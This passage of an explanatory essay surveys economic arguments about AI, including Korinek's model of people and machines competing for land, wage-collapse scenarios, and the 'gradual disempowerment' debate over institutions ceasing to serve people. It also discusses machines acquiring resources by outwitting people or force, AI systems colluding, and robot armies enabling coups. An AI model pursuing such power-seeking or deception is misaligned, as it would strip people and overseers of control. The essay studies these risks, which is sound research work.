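Profits do not predict growth much better. Secchi (2010) reported in *Corporate performances and market selection. Some comparative evidence* that the growth of French and Italian industrial firms had little or no connection with productivity or profitability. *Testing the Principle of "Growth of the Fitter"* followed 9,721 French manufacturers from 1996 to 2002 and found that higher past profits led to faster growth in sales and employment but slower growth in value added, which is roughly a firm's sales minus what it buys from other firms.

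These studies challenge Pueyo's argument only indirectly. They tested whether productive or profitable firms grow faster, while his argument needs firms that pay out less to grow faster and become more common. Such firms could grow faster without becoming more common. Holm, Andersen and Metcalfe point out that firms have many interacting characteristics and operate in several markets at once, so a characteristic associated with growth may not spread. For instance, a firm that pays no dividends has more money to reinvest but may find it harder to raise money from outside. Metcalfe is also one of the economists Pueyo cited for the claim that firms maximise growth.

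The evidence on wages is more favourable to Pueyo. In *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues found that labour's share of income had fallen largely because sales moved to firms where that share was already low, and less because the share fell at the average firm. Pueyo's equation describes this kind of selection, in which firms that spend a small part of their income on wages come to make up more of the economy. The workers at those firms were not necessarily badly paid, because a firm's labour share is also low when each worker brings in a lot of revenue.

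### Will shareholders accept firms that never pay?

Companies in the S&P 500, an index of about 500 of the largest American companies, spent a record $1.02 trillion buying back their own shares in the year to September 2025 (S&P Dow Jones Indices, 2025). Buybacks, like dividends, return cash to shareholders. Dividends per share on the index rose in 2025 for the sixteenth year in a row (S&P Dow Jones Indices, 2026). These payouts would be hard to explain if selection were rapidly eliminating firms that pay their owners.

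The companies spending most on AI have recently moved in the other direction. 李 (2026), in *微软等五大科技巨头因AI开支大砍八成回购 股东回报比例创至少15年新低*, reports an October 2026 Reuters analysis of the accounts of Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle. In the first nine months of the year, the five companies returned 9.3% of their operating cash flow to shareholders, down from 27.4% a year earlier and the lowest share in at least 15 years. Buybacks fell by 83%, while dividends rose from $33.9 billion to $37 billion. Capital spending doubled to $556.9 billion, more than the $542.9 billion their operations brought in. Ehsan (2026), in *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In From Operations*, expects the widening gap to force choices that directly hurt shareholders.

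The companies had to pay for their dividends and buybacks out of cash reserves, borrowing or new shares. That makes them more dependent on outside investors, the opposite of the "breakaway" that Edhan and Hellman describe. The investors are presumably accepting less cash now because they expect more later, so these figures are weak evidence that Pueyo's i is falling towards zero. Shareholders can also sell their shares whenever they want money, as they can with Amazon, which pays no dividend and has not bought back shares since 2022.

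Their patience also has limits. InternetUA's *Техногіганти витратять $750 млрд на штучний інтелект попри уповільнення основного бізнесу* (2026) described investors as increasingly critical of AI spending and reported that Alphabet lost almost $500 billion in market value after publishing its quarterly results. Its search advertising growth had also slowed, so AI spending was probably not the only cause.

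A company that could never pay out profits would struggle to sell shares. This is probably one reason nonprofit hospitals and universities have existed for centuries without driving out companies that have shareholders. OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015 and set up a profit-making arm in 2019 because it needed more money than donors would give. The promise of future profit attracts investors, whose money helps a company grow quickly. Pueyo's ownerless firms would lack that money while they were still too small to fund themselves.

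Takeovers are another check on hoarding. If a company hoards so much that its shares are worth less than its assets, somebody can buy the shares and hand out the money. Dutta and Radner note that takeovers are expensive, so the threat of a takeover may limit hoarding without ending it. A foundation or an LLC with no members has no shares to buy, so it is safe from takeover.

### What if governments tax and regulate?

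Pueyo also considered a milder scenario, in which governments keep competition but use taxes and regulation to give people some of the wealth. He doubted that this would work. Global competition makes it hard for any government to take power back from markets, and this gets harder as society comes to depend on software and companies get better at shaping what people want. He quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who said in 2015 that nobody knew how to write regulations for such a "bewildering variety of software". He also thought that competition would tend to break down any arrangement that kept paying people who contributed nothing to firms' growth.

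Russell's difficulty matters less for rules about money than for rules about software, because a government can tax profits, or make companies pay them out, without having to define dangerous AI. If the law required both firms in the earlier example to distribute half of their profits, both would grow by 5% a year and neither would gain on the other. American law already taxes earnings that a corporation keeps beyond the reasonable needs of its business, but a company saving for a data centre can usually call that a need. The country's 1% tax on buybacks slightly discourages companies from returning money to shareholders.

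Competition between countries is a more serious obstacle. If one country required companies to pay out half of their profits and its neighbour did not, companies in the neighbouring country could grow twice as fast, and some companies from the first country would move there. A government can reduce the incentive to move by taxing a company's sales within its borders, wherever the company is based. That works as long as the company needs customers there, but it would do little about firms that sold only to one another from a country that welcomed them.

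Agreements between governments could close that gap, and would be easier to reach while most large companies still need human customers and investors. Pueyo thought the point of no return might come well before superintelligence.

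## Korinek's model of people and machines competing for scarce resources

Pueyo's equation shows how firms could stop paying people, but not how people and machines would divide land and energy. The economist Anton Korinek modeled that division and presented the model in several talks in 2018 and 2019. In *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, Korinek (2018) imagined an observer from another galaxy watching people and machines interact. People carry little black boxes and check them constantly, so the observer cannot easily tell who controls whom. Korinek thought the observer would see two types of moderately intelligent entity living in symbiosis.

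Economists normally treat people as agents, who consume goods and supply labour, and machines as objects, which people buy as investments. Korinek described both as entities that absorb resources, supply labour and can multiply. "Humans consume food and machines absorb electricity," he told the Darden School of Business, where he taught, and he considered the basic economic function the same. A machine can absorb resources without being conscious, as computer viruses already do.

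### Market clearing and population growth

In the model, people and machines together absorb everything the economy produces. Economists call this a market-clearing condition:

X_h + X_m = Y = F(A_h·L_h, A_m·L_m, T)

The letter h stands for humans and m for machines.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| X_h, X_m | Output that people and machines absorb, such as food and housing, or electricity and spare parts |
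| Y | Total output |
| F | The production function, which gives the output that any set of inputs can produce |
| L_h, L_m | Labour that people and machines supply |
| A_h, A_m | Productivity of each unit of that labour |
| T | An irreproducible factor, such as land, whose supply nobody can increase by producing more of it |

The other equation describes how each population grows:

N′ = G(x) × N

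N is the number of people or machines now, and N′ is the number in the next period. Each one absorbs an amount x, and the growth function G depends on x. If G is 1.1, a population of 100 grows to 110, and if G is 0.9, it shrinks to 90. When x is at the subsistence level, s, G equals 1 and the population stays the same.

This is the theory of the English economist Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that population grows until scarce food stops it. It fits machines better than people, since birth rates in rich countries have fallen as incomes have risen. But the worrying results depend only on the less controversial half of the theory, that the population shrinks if people cannot afford what they need.

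*The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)* (Korinek, 2019) also applied these terms to American national accounts, counting household consumption as human absorption and investment as machine absorption. In the second quarter of 2018, human absorption was 68% of GDP and machine absorption was 18%. Korinek thought the machine figure was much too low, because firms record most of what machines use as running costs. But the figures are weak evidence that machines are competing with people. Firms usually invest so that their owners can consume more later, and calling the investment machine absorption does not change who benefits. The label would matter more if the profits never reached anyone, as in Pueyo's scenario. Korinek did see large technology companies as early examples of artificial agents, partly because their shareholders have so little control over them.

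### When machines help people and when they compete

The absorption frontier is the set of all combinations of people and machines that an economy can support permanently. Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, worked it out for a simple economy in which machines can do any job that people do:

Y = T^α × (A_h·L_h + A_m·L_m)^(1 − α)

Here, α is the share of output that goes to the owners of land.

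Suppose there are 100 units of land and α is one half. Each person does one unit of work and needs one unit of output to live. A hundred people then produce 100 units, exactly enough to support them. One more worker would add only half a unit, because the land is already crowded.

Suppose a machine also needs one unit of output for its upkeep. If it does as much work as one person, it adds half a unit and uses a whole one, so every machine leaves less for people. If it does the work of four people, the first machine adds two units and uses one, leaving an extra unit for people. In this example, a machine must do the work of more than two people to leave more for them. In general, machines can help people when (1 − α) × A_m/s_m is greater than A_h/s_h, where s is the subsistence level of each.

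With machines that do the work of four, the ends of the frontier look like this:

| | People | Machines | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No machines | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| As many people as possible | 133 | 67 | 200 |
| As many machines as possible | 0 | 400 | 400 |

The economy can now support a third more people. Wages have halved, from half a unit per person to a quarter, but each person's income from land has risen from half a unit to three quarters. People gain from the machines only because people receive all the rent, while the machines receive just enough for their upkeep. Korinek noted that one could describe this as people owning the machines, or as the machines being free but without wealth.

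If the machines received the rent instead, the economy would move towards the other end of the frontier, where 400 machines produce 400 units and absorb all of that output. The market still clears, with X_h at zero and X_m equal to Y. Korinek therefore rejected the idea that an economy needs people to provide demand, which readers raised as an objection to Alexander's automated companies. Whether machines could mine, build and repair everything they need is an engineering question.

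### Three ways for people to survive

Korinek then asked what happens if machines keep getting more productive. He showed that the number of people, and the amount an extra worker adds to output, both fall towards zero unless at least one of three conditions holds:

1. People keep all the income from scarce factors, as they do at the human end of the frontier. This means machines have no property rights of their own.
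2. Machines have no use for any of the scarce factors that people's goods require.
3. Machines need something that only human labour can help produce.

Horses met none of these conditions. Korinek cited the economist Wassily Leontief, who predicted in 1983 that people would lose their role in production as horses had when tractors arrived. Horses owned nothing, they ate crops from land that farmers could use for other things, and tractors could do the horses' work. The most obvious difference between people and horses is that people own property.

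### The land example

A simple example shows how people could lose land while their incomes rise. Suppose there are 100 units of land, people need 50 of them, and people and machines each spend half their income renting land.

| | At the start | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Human income | 900 | 9,000 |
| Machine income | 100 | 91,000 |
| Total spending on land | 500 | 50,000 |
| Yearly rent for one unit | 5 | 500 |
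| Land that people can afford | 90 units | 9 units |

People have ten times as much money, but the rent is a hundred times higher. They end up with 9 units of land, 41 fewer than they need. They may be able to buy far more clothes and films than before, because machines can produce more of those.

This could happen quickly. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) uses data on American industry to estimate that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. If machine income doubled every year, it would grow from 100 to 91,000 in just under ten years. Human income would have to grow by about 26% a year to reach 9,000 in that time, which is a generous assumption.

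The result depends heavily on the share of their income that machines spend on land. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), an essay with Dwarkesh Patel, the economist Philip Trammell puts the share of world income that goes to the owners of natural resources at about 5%. If machines spent only 5% of their income on land while people still spent half, people would keep just under 50 units, almost exactly what they need. Trammell thinks the resource owners' share may stay low for a long time, but would presumably approach 100% if solar panels and robot factories eventually filled the world.

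### Comparative advantage

A common reply is that people will always have something to trade. In the nineteenth century, the English economist David Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. The gains depend on comparative advantage, which a country has in a good if it gives up less of other goods to produce it than the other country does.

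Suppose a machine can make 100 parts or 20 meals in an hour, and a person can make one part or two meals. Each meal means five fewer parts if the machine makes it, but only half a part fewer if the person does. If a meal sells for two parts, the person can spend the hour cooking two meals and trade them for four parts, instead of making one part. The machine's owner gains too, because making those two meals with the machine would have meant ten fewer parts.

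Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, discuss this reply by comparing people to ants. Even a mind as far above people as people are above ants might find it useful to trade with people, because its own time has other uses. Restrepo reaches a similar conclusion, since a worker in his model saves computing power that the economy can use elsewhere. But he points out that Ricardo's principle does not reserve any kind of work for people. When one country is much larger than its trading partner, it may produce both goods, and then its costs determine the price of each.

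Comparative advantage also does not guarantee a wage that people can live on. The cook in the example needs a kitchen. If machines become so plentiful that an hour of machine time is cheap, the owner of a machine that makes 20 meals an hour in that kitchen can offer more rent than a person who makes two. The person could then be left with nowhere to cook, despite still having a comparative advantage in cooking.

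Restrepo has a better argument for why people as a group should not lose. If some workers moved to a zone without AGI and carried on as before, they would earn what they earned in the old economy. An efficient new economy must therefore pay them at least as much, since otherwise it would be more efficient to let them leave. He acknowledges that the argument fails if production needs other scarce resources, because the zone would have to compete for them. He expects the losses to be limited, partly because AI could also help expand the supply of energy and usable land. He adds that wages and land rents together would still rise, and that "we own these other factors just as we own labor". This is much less reassuring for people who rent land than for people who own it.

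### Property rights and land ownership

In the land example, people lose their land because they cannot pay the rent, and nobody steals anything. This counts against another reply, which is that machines, or the companies that run them, cannot take what belongs to people as long as courts protect property.

The later rent on all 100 units of land is 50,000, while people's whole income, including any rent they receive, is 9,000, so they can own at most 18 units. At the start, the rent on all the land was 500 and people earned 900, so they could have owned all of it. Either most people were tenants from the beginning, or they sold their land.

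Now suppose that people own all the land and keep it. Half of all income is spent on land, so people receive half of all income as rent, even if their wages are zero. Like the machines, they spend half of their income on land, so they occupy at least 50 units. This holds even if machine income grows a thousandfold, because the rent that people receive grows with it. If people also earn 9% of the other half of income, they can afford 54.5 units.

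Ownership also protects people for a simpler reason, which is that those who own the 50 units of land they need can stay there and refuse every offer, however high the rent elsewhere. They would still need money for things their land does not provide.

Owners may not refuse to sell, though. Korinek expected machines to gain resources legally because they may be more productive and more patient than people. A patient buyer will pay more for an asset whose benefits lie far in the future. If people sold 1% of their remaining land each year, after 69 years they would own less than half of the land they started with, even though each sale might have made sense for the family selling.

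He also listed ways to gain resources outside the market, including outwitting people and using force. Property rights offer little protection against these methods unless people have enough political influence to get them enforced.

### Who would own the machines

If people own the machines as well as the land, they also receive the 91,000 units of machine income. Machines then cannot crowd out people as a group, but people who own very little may still lose out to those who own a great deal.

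About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt overall, according to Trammell, and 42% owned no shares in 2022. Housing makes up about half of the wealth held by the poorer half of the country. He doubts that an ordinary house would gain much value from automation, because most of its value comes from the building or from being near other people. The price of the median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana, so a family could own a home and still own very little of the land that would be useful for machines.

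Trammell revises the French economist Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality tends to keep growing because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell thinks this tendency corrected itself in the past. As the rich accumulated capital, returns fell and wages rose, because extra hammers are of little use without more hands to hold them. Robots that can use the hammers would remove that correction. Those who were richest when automation was completed, or their heirs, could then end up owning nearly everything, especially those who saved the most.

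Today a person who loses everything can usually get a job. After full automation, a family that spent its capital could not earn it back by working, so one reckless generation could leave its descendants poor for good.

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replied that the essay combines several questions that are hard to keep track of at once, such as how easily machines replace workers, how fast equipment wears out and who really pays a tax on capital. A small shareholder whose share of all income shrinks need not be worse off, unless the price of land rises faster than their income.

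### When wages rise and when they collapse

Most people depend more on wages than on property, so it matters a great deal how long wages would hold up. NBER's *The Economics of Transformative AI* attributes the growth in wages since the Industrial Revolution to the scarcity of labour. Factories and machines multiplied, workers became the bottleneck, and living standards in advanced economies rose about twentyfold. AI could end that scarcity by allowing firms to produce human-level intelligence.

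In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model this competition as a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. They divide all work into small tasks, from simple to complex, and machines take over the simplest first. Automation raises wages by making the economy more productive, but it also lowers them by crowding workers into the remaining tasks. Building more capital also raises wages, because it provides enough machines for the automated tasks while firms still need people for the rest.

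Labour stays scarce, and earns more than capital, as long as

K/L > Φ/(1 − Φ)

K is the amount of capital, L the amount of labour, and Φ the fraction of tasks that machines can do. One unit of capital does as much in an automated task as one unit of labour. If there are nine units of capital per worker, labour stops being scarce when machines can do 90% of tasks.

Wages start to fall before that point. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, with ten units of capital per worker, wages climb steeply until machines can do about 83% of tasks, then drop by about 85% before automation reaches 91%. Rising wages are therefore not good evidence that a collapse is far off, because wages can rise fastest shortly before they collapse.

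If there are always some tasks that machines cannot yet do, the outcome depends on how quickly those tasks disappear. With the values in Korinek and Suh's simulations, wages grow forever if the fraction of tasks left to people shrinks by less than 18% a year, and they grow fastest when it shrinks by 9%. Above 18%, firms cannot build capital fast enough to keep labour scarce, and wages collapse and stay low. These figures come from a model in which capital can multiply very quickly, so they are not forecasts.

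If machines can eventually do every task, wages collapse no matter how much people save. In a scenario where full automation takes 20 years, wages rise a little before they fall, and in one where it takes five years, they collapse after about three. Korinek and Suh also simulate a burst of automation that leaves many difficult tasks to people. Wages collapse at first but start growing after about nine years, once there is enough capital to make labour scarce again.

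Scarce land or minerals make the outlook for workers worse. When Korinek and Suh add a fixed factor that receives 10% of output to their mildest scenario, in which some tasks can always be done only by people, wages peak after about ten years and labour stops being scarce after 25. The fixed factor limits how much capital is worth building, so automation eventually outpaces capital growth. Automated research could have the opposite effect by making both people and machines more productive, but Korinek and Suh did not combine the two effects in one model.

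Wages collapse in Korinek and Suh's model but end up higher on average than before AGI in Restrepo's, mainly because the models have different starting points. Restrepo's workers begin with no computing power at all, whereas Korinek and Suh's workers see their wages fall from a peak reached with the help of abundant capital. After the collapse, in the version without land, they earn what they would have earned with no capital to work with.

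Economies today may still be on the rising part of the curve. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, show that a lower labour share can mean higher wages. They estimate that the labour share is above the wage-maximising level in the United States and eleven other industrialised countries, so more automation should raise wages in all of them. They attribute 16% of the growth in inflation-adjusted American wages between 1954 and 2019 to the falling labour share. This is good evidence that a fall in the share is not always a loss for workers, but data from those years cannot show what would happen once machines could do nearly everything.

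### Korinek's three policies

The danger in Korinek's model comes from the scarcity of land and other factors that can't be reproduced, so his policies are meant to keep enough of them available to people.

**A subsistence income.** Governments could pay everyone enough to live on, but the payment would have to rise with the price of scarce goods. In the land example, 50 units cost 250 a year to rent at the start, but 250 later rents only half a unit. If their spending habits stayed the same, people would then need another 41,000 of income to occupy 50 units, or 45% of what the machines earn. In *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation*, Bond and Kremens (2023) also favour a tax-funded basic income if all national income starts flowing to the owners of capital.

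A tax on land could pay for this without reducing the amount of land or driving it abroad. In the example, a tax that took all the rent and gave it to people would have the same effect as letting them own all the land. But such a tax cannot raise more than the rent, and at rent's current share of about 5% of income, it would do little to limit inequality. Trammell therefore also wants high taxes on capital, with richer owners paying higher rates. Capital can move abroad, however, and automation could make it move faster. If investors put all new money into the country with lower taxes, that country would have twice as much capital as its neighbour after around a decade with returns of 5% a year, or after one year with returns of 100%.

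**Property reserved for humans.** Governments could give people land, or a yearly amount of energy, that they may use but may not sell to machines. Korinek called this a "human reservation". It would prevent people from selling to machines a little at a time, and it would keep working however high prices rose. Fifty units would be enough in the land example. Trammell similarly suggests limiting how fast people can spend the capital that they and their heirs will have to live on.

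The restriction could also hurt the people it protects, since a family that needs money for medical treatment could not sell its land to the highest bidder if that bidder were a machine. It would also be hard to enforce if machines could buy through companies, which the law already treats as persons. The rule would have to be based on who controls a buyer and who benefits from the purchase.

**Steering technical progress.** Governments could favour technologies that leave people with valuable work or reduce their need for scarce resources. If better farming and building cut the land people need from 50 units to eight, the nine units they could afford would be enough.

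A society could also slow automation. In Korinek and Suh's 20-year scenario, a government that wants wages to grow as fast as possible does nothing for the first 14 years and then holds automation back, so wages keep growing instead of collapsing. The economy loses little output at first but eventually gives up almost everything it could have produced. Society could also reserve some jobs for people, such as those of judges and priests, and enough of these "nostalgic jobs" would keep labour scarce. If only one country slowed automation, its people would have to compete for imported minerals and energy with buyers from much richer economies.

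## How institutions could stop serving people once they no longer need them

Korinek's policies all depend on a government that is willing to protect people from richer buyers. Governments have had practical reasons to do this because they need people to work, pay taxes and fight. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., January 2025) argues that AI could remove those reasons, and that the economy and culture could gradually stop serving people in a similar way. The International Conference on Machine Learning published a shorter version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), as a position paper, which argues for a view.

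They make six claims:

1. Economies, governments and cultures mostly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. People influence these systems deliberately, for example by voting and shopping, and also without trying, because the systems need human work and thought.
3. As the systems come to need people less, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. The systems already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
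5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others. A rich company can pay for lobbying, for instance, and the new rules can make it richer.
6. If all of these systems drift far enough, people will be unable to command resources or affect what happens, and perhaps unable even to stay alive.

In an interview published by the careers charity 80,000 Hours in January 2026, Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, used clickbait to illustrate a bad incentive. Viewers regret the time they spend on it and its producers know what they are making, but longer educational videos get fewer views. Giving every producer an obedient AI assistant would not change which videos the market rewards.

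### Explicit and implicit alignment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between implicit alignment, where institutions serve people because they need them, and explicit alignment, where people deliberately influence institutions. In a town with one large factory, residents can elect a council that limits the factory's smoke, which is explicit alignment. The owner also has a reason to limit the smoke because the workers need breathable air to do their jobs, which is implicit alignment. If robots replace the workers, that reason disappears. The council remains but has less bargaining power, because residents can no longer strike and the town's taxes no longer come from their wages.

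Duvenaud thinks that being needed has protected people more than any form of government has. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he told 80,000 Hours. He said that even North Korea's government has to feed its farmers and soldiers, and that the most murderous governments in history killed only a fraction of their people. But few rulers have wanted to kill everyone, so the survival of most people is weak evidence that being needed protected them.

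In an account Duvenaud credits to Allan Dafoe, Prussia began educating ordinary people in the 1700s because armies with muskets needed soldiers with some schooling. The elite disliked the idea, but military competition forced them to accept it. If competition gave ordinary people more power because states needed them, it could also remove that power as the need declines. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, doubted that this would happen quickly, because people in a country like Britain would still want elections even if nobody had a job. Duvenaud agreed that support for democracy would probably fade gradually.

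### Four reasons to replace people

Kulveit and colleagues expect firms to adopt AI even if many managers would rather keep their staff, partly because AI systems can make decisions faster than managers and are cheap to copy. Firms that employ people must also pay minimum wages and payroll taxes and keep workplaces safe, while using software carries almost no such obligations.

Finally, people may stop investing in human skills before machines have fully replaced workers. If students, universities and companies expect software to do a job within ten years, they will spend less on training for it. People then become worse at the job, which strengthens the case for replacing them.

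Attitudes could change too. Duvenaud expects that once machines operate more safely than surgeons, it will seem as reckless for a hospital to let a human operate as to let a visiting child do it. Even people who love human doctors would then choose the machine.

People who lost their wages might at first become poorer only in relative terms. Duvenaud expects a long period in which goods and services are cheap and most people live in something like a luxury apartment while the machine economy grows. They would start to become poorer in absolute terms later, when that economy had doubled enough times to make land or energy scarce.

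Owning a home would help, as it does in Korinek's model, but taxes could weaken that protection. Suppose a family has a cash income of 20,000 a year, owns land that would rent for 1,000 a year, and pays a 10% tax on that rent. The tax is 100, or 0.5% of the family's income. If its income doubles while rents rise a hundredfold, the tax becomes 10,000, or a quarter of its income. Duvenaud pointed out that people already defend property taxes for pushing older owners out of houses larger than they need. A government that wanted to avoid this could return the money to residents.

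### How a change in taxes could change the rules

Suppose a country taxes wages at 30% and profits at 15%. AI then doubles its output, while wages fall by two thirds.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 600 | 200 |
| Profits | 400 | 1,800 |
| Tax on wages | 180 | 60 |
| Tax on profits | 60 | 270 |
| Total tax | 240 | 330 |

The government has more to spend than before and could treat its citizens better. But taxes on wages used to supply 75% of its revenue and now supply 18%. If half the workforce goes on strike for a month, the government loses 0.8% of its annual revenue in wage taxes, compared with 3% before. If companies that earn a third of all profits move abroad, it loses 27% of its annual revenue, compared with 8% before.

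Suppose those companies ask the government to drop a rule requiring a person to review every loan refusal. Voters like the rule, but a government that fears losing a quarter of its revenue may drop it anyway. Lenders then dismiss their reviewers, wages fall a little further, and the companies' next request is harder to refuse. The companies can also spend profits on advertising, or on AI assistants that describe the change favourably, so that fewer voters object next time.

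Institutions could begin to stop serving people without mass unemployment. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models an economy in which everyone who wants work has it, even as automation moves tasks and their income from workers to capital. Firms rent this capital at the world market price. Unemployment figures would therefore not show the change in who funds the government.

However, the link between taxes and political power may be weaker than the example assumes. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, accepts the overall argument but doubts that this link matters much. He recalls that Mitt Romney complained during the 2012 presidential campaign about the 47% of Americans who paid no income tax, but those people could still vote. Mowshowitz thinks people's ability to stop working or rebel matters more.

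Automation could make it easier to stage a coup and harder to protest. A general who attempts a coup today has to persuade many soldiers to join, and Duvenaud noted that people can telephone soldiers they know to find out who is in charge. With an army of robots, a few people with the right passwords might be able to seize power. He also mentioned the Canadian truckers who blocked the capital in 2022 to protest against a vaccine requirement. If trucks drove themselves, there would be no drivers to stage such a blockade.

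Governments might also have more reason to restrict protest. If most people live on a state payment, Duvenaud argued, the main way to get richer is to campaign for a larger one, and people without jobs have plenty of time to do so. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a possible outcome in which public outrage makes human debate look inefficient, so officials hand more decisions to AI. People then lose the skills they would need to challenge those decisions, and their votes change little.

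### States that live on oil

Some governments, which political scientists call rentier states, already get most of their money from something other than their citizens' work. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares them to governments funded by AI companies, which it argues would lose their incentive to look after citizens. It recommends that governments tax AI before that incentive disappears.

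Duvenaud described Saudi Arabia as a country where oil money supports comfortable jobs for a privileged class, whose members can lose them if they cause political trouble. Norway, by contrast, has shared its oil wealth through a strong democratic government. It was already a democracy when it found oil in the late 1960s, so whether democracy comes before the money may matter more than where the money comes from. Rich democracies that adopt AI would start from a position similar to Norway's.

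Research on larger groups of countries is also divided. Michael Ross reported in 2001 that oil exporters tended to be less democratic than similar countries without oil. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who followed countries over much longer periods, found in 2011 that dependence on oil had not generally made them more authoritarian.

Oil states such as Norway and Saudi Arabia offer evidence that institutions can survive a change in revenue, but neither country has tested the most worrying part of the argument, which is whether institutions can survive once people have no economic use. Most Norwegian adults still have jobs and pay taxes, and Saudi Arabia needs soldiers, police and millions of foreign workers. An oil field also cannot be moved, whereas an AI company can threaten to build its next data centre in another country.

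### Culture and human values

Culture matters to the argument because it shapes what people ask of companies and governments. Kulveit and colleagues treat ideas and customs as things that spread or die out. In the past, a group whose customs stopped it from feeding or defending itself tended to disappear or copy its neighbours. Duvenaud's extreme example was the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that he said rejected violence and sex.

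If machines produce the goods and fight the wars, a society can adopt customs that are bad for people without becoming poorer or weaker. AI systems could also begin to create and spread culture. They already write much of what people read, and if they come to communicate mainly with one another, ideas that few people like or even notice could spread among them.

Values that help any competitor would probably survive. Duvenaud expects future beings of almost any kind to see, communicate and remember. He is less confident that children's laughter, family farms and particular human languages will survive, because nobody needs them to compete.

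Duvenaud's present-day example was GPT-4o, a chatbot model that OpenAI tried to withdraw in August 2025 when it introduced GPT-5. Many users had become attached to the old model, and their complaints led OpenAI to bring it back. Duvenaud acknowledged that this was not disempowerment, since people got what they asked for, but he saw it as an early sign that people will campaign to give machines resources. OpenAI still removed the model from ChatGPT in February 2026.

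Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies how AI could help people seize power, made the main objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He argued that even if AI produces nearly all culture, people will still be the ones paying for it as long as they have most of the money. Culture that harms the people who adopt it should also lose appeal, because others will see them doing badly and copy people who are flourishing.

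Kulveit replied that this treats people's preferences as fixed, when culture largely creates them. He pointed to anonymous social media accounts whose owners have almost no money but influence much richer people. Davidson answered that people will own the AI systems that make culture. Ownership helps only if the owners care about more than revenue, and the owners of a clickbait company, for example, may never look at what it publishes.

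Another commenter on Davidson's essay suggested that French aristocrats read Voltaire, although he mocked them, because few writers were as witty. The commenter contrasted this with AI, which could make wit so cheap that a small budget would buy plenty. If supporters of human interests paid for only 1% of AI-made content, that 1% might still be as entertaining as the rest, and people could choose what they preferred.

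*Memetic Capture* (2026) goes further than Kulveit and colleagues by making culture the starting point. It describes a spiral in which bad culture leads to bad politics, bad politics to weak regulation, and weak regulation to faster adoption of AI. It presents social media recommendations as proof that this has begun, but the evidence is mixed. In experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election, Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced the usual feed with a chronological one for three months and found little effect on users' political attitudes.

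Some people deny that the loss of human control would be bad. Wiblin pointed out that people might use conscious AI systems without caring how they felt, in which case it could be better for the systems to have some power of their own. Davidson thinks that leaving decisions to well-aligned AI could be an improvement, because people are often selfish and incompetent. Duvenaud was willing to accept that machines might eventually make most decisions, provided that people would approve of the results if asked. He did not want competition to settle the matter, since there is no reason to expect the beings that grow fastest to live best or treat others well.

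### Would owners let it happen?

Davidson objects to the economic argument much as the alignment researcher objected to Critch. People may stop earning wages, but if they own the machines, they still receive all the income. They can ask AI to invest it for them, much as venture capitalists invest for clients now. If AI systems do earn money, competition among them may leave them only enough to pay for the computers they run on, or governments can tax them. He expects wealth to become very concentrated but to remain owned by humans.

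Kulveit replied that it is hard to buy a share of everything when technology is transforming the economy. Duvenaud similarly pointed out that several of the leading AI companies at the time were private, so most people could not invest in them directly. He compared future owners to English aristocrats before the Industrial Revolution, who had land and political connections but missed most of the new wealth. But as one commenter noted, restrictions on investing would normally apply to AI systems too, which favours people who already have access.

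Ownership also depends on courts and governments. Property rights would matter more than they do now, because people without wages could not earn back what the state took. But those people would have less power to defend their rights.

The argument about leaders is harder for Kulveit and colleagues to answer. Davidson asked why the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would compete so fiercely that they lost control themselves, when they could see the danger coming and are few enough to negotiate. He thinks a small group seizing extreme power or misaligned AI causing a catastrophe is about ten times more likely than all of humanity losing power after engineers have solved alignment.

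Kulveit doubts that leaders control their institutions as much as this argument assumes. The British tax authority still collects money in the king's name, for example, but the king no longer decides how to spend it. He also asks whom a government's AI systems would obey. If they serve the state as an institution, politicians may end up approving whatever the systems propose. If they obey the president personally, the country becomes a dictatorship.

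A commenter noticed a weakness in the example of the monarchy. English kings knew they were losing power. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, James II lost his throne, and later kings gave way partly because they knew what had happened to others. Their history looks more like a series of open conflicts than a gradual drift.

Mowshowitz quotes Tyler Cowen asking when humans had ever been in control. Cowen expects AI systems in different countries and companies to check one another, as rival groups of people do now, and sees little reason to think they would collude against humanity. Mowshowitz replied that the argument does not depend on collusion. Competition among people does not protect monkeys, which survive where people choose to leave them a forest. Checks and balances among machines would protect people only if at least some powerful machines, or their owners, wanted to protect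 them.

### Advisers that warn their users

Trustworthy AI could tell people what was happening while they still had the power to stop it. Duvenaud called this the biggest reason for hope. An AI adviser could explain which law would weaken voters' power and help them organise against it.

Good advice may not be enough if everyone has to act together. Duvenaud said that many people could see the First World War coming, and that some of their efforts to prevent it made it more likely. At a conference he helped organise, one speaker argued that competition between states limits what they can spend on their citizens. Another participant replied with a game-theory model in which two rival powers can keep spending heavily on welfare. The model covers only two powers, but it shows that competition need not use up all the resources states could spend on their citizens.

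Governments might also restrict the advice AI gives citizens. Nearly everyone wants AI to refuse to help terrorists, but a government could also ban it from helping people organise an effective protest. Officials would then have AI that did whatever they asked, while citizens had a weaker version.

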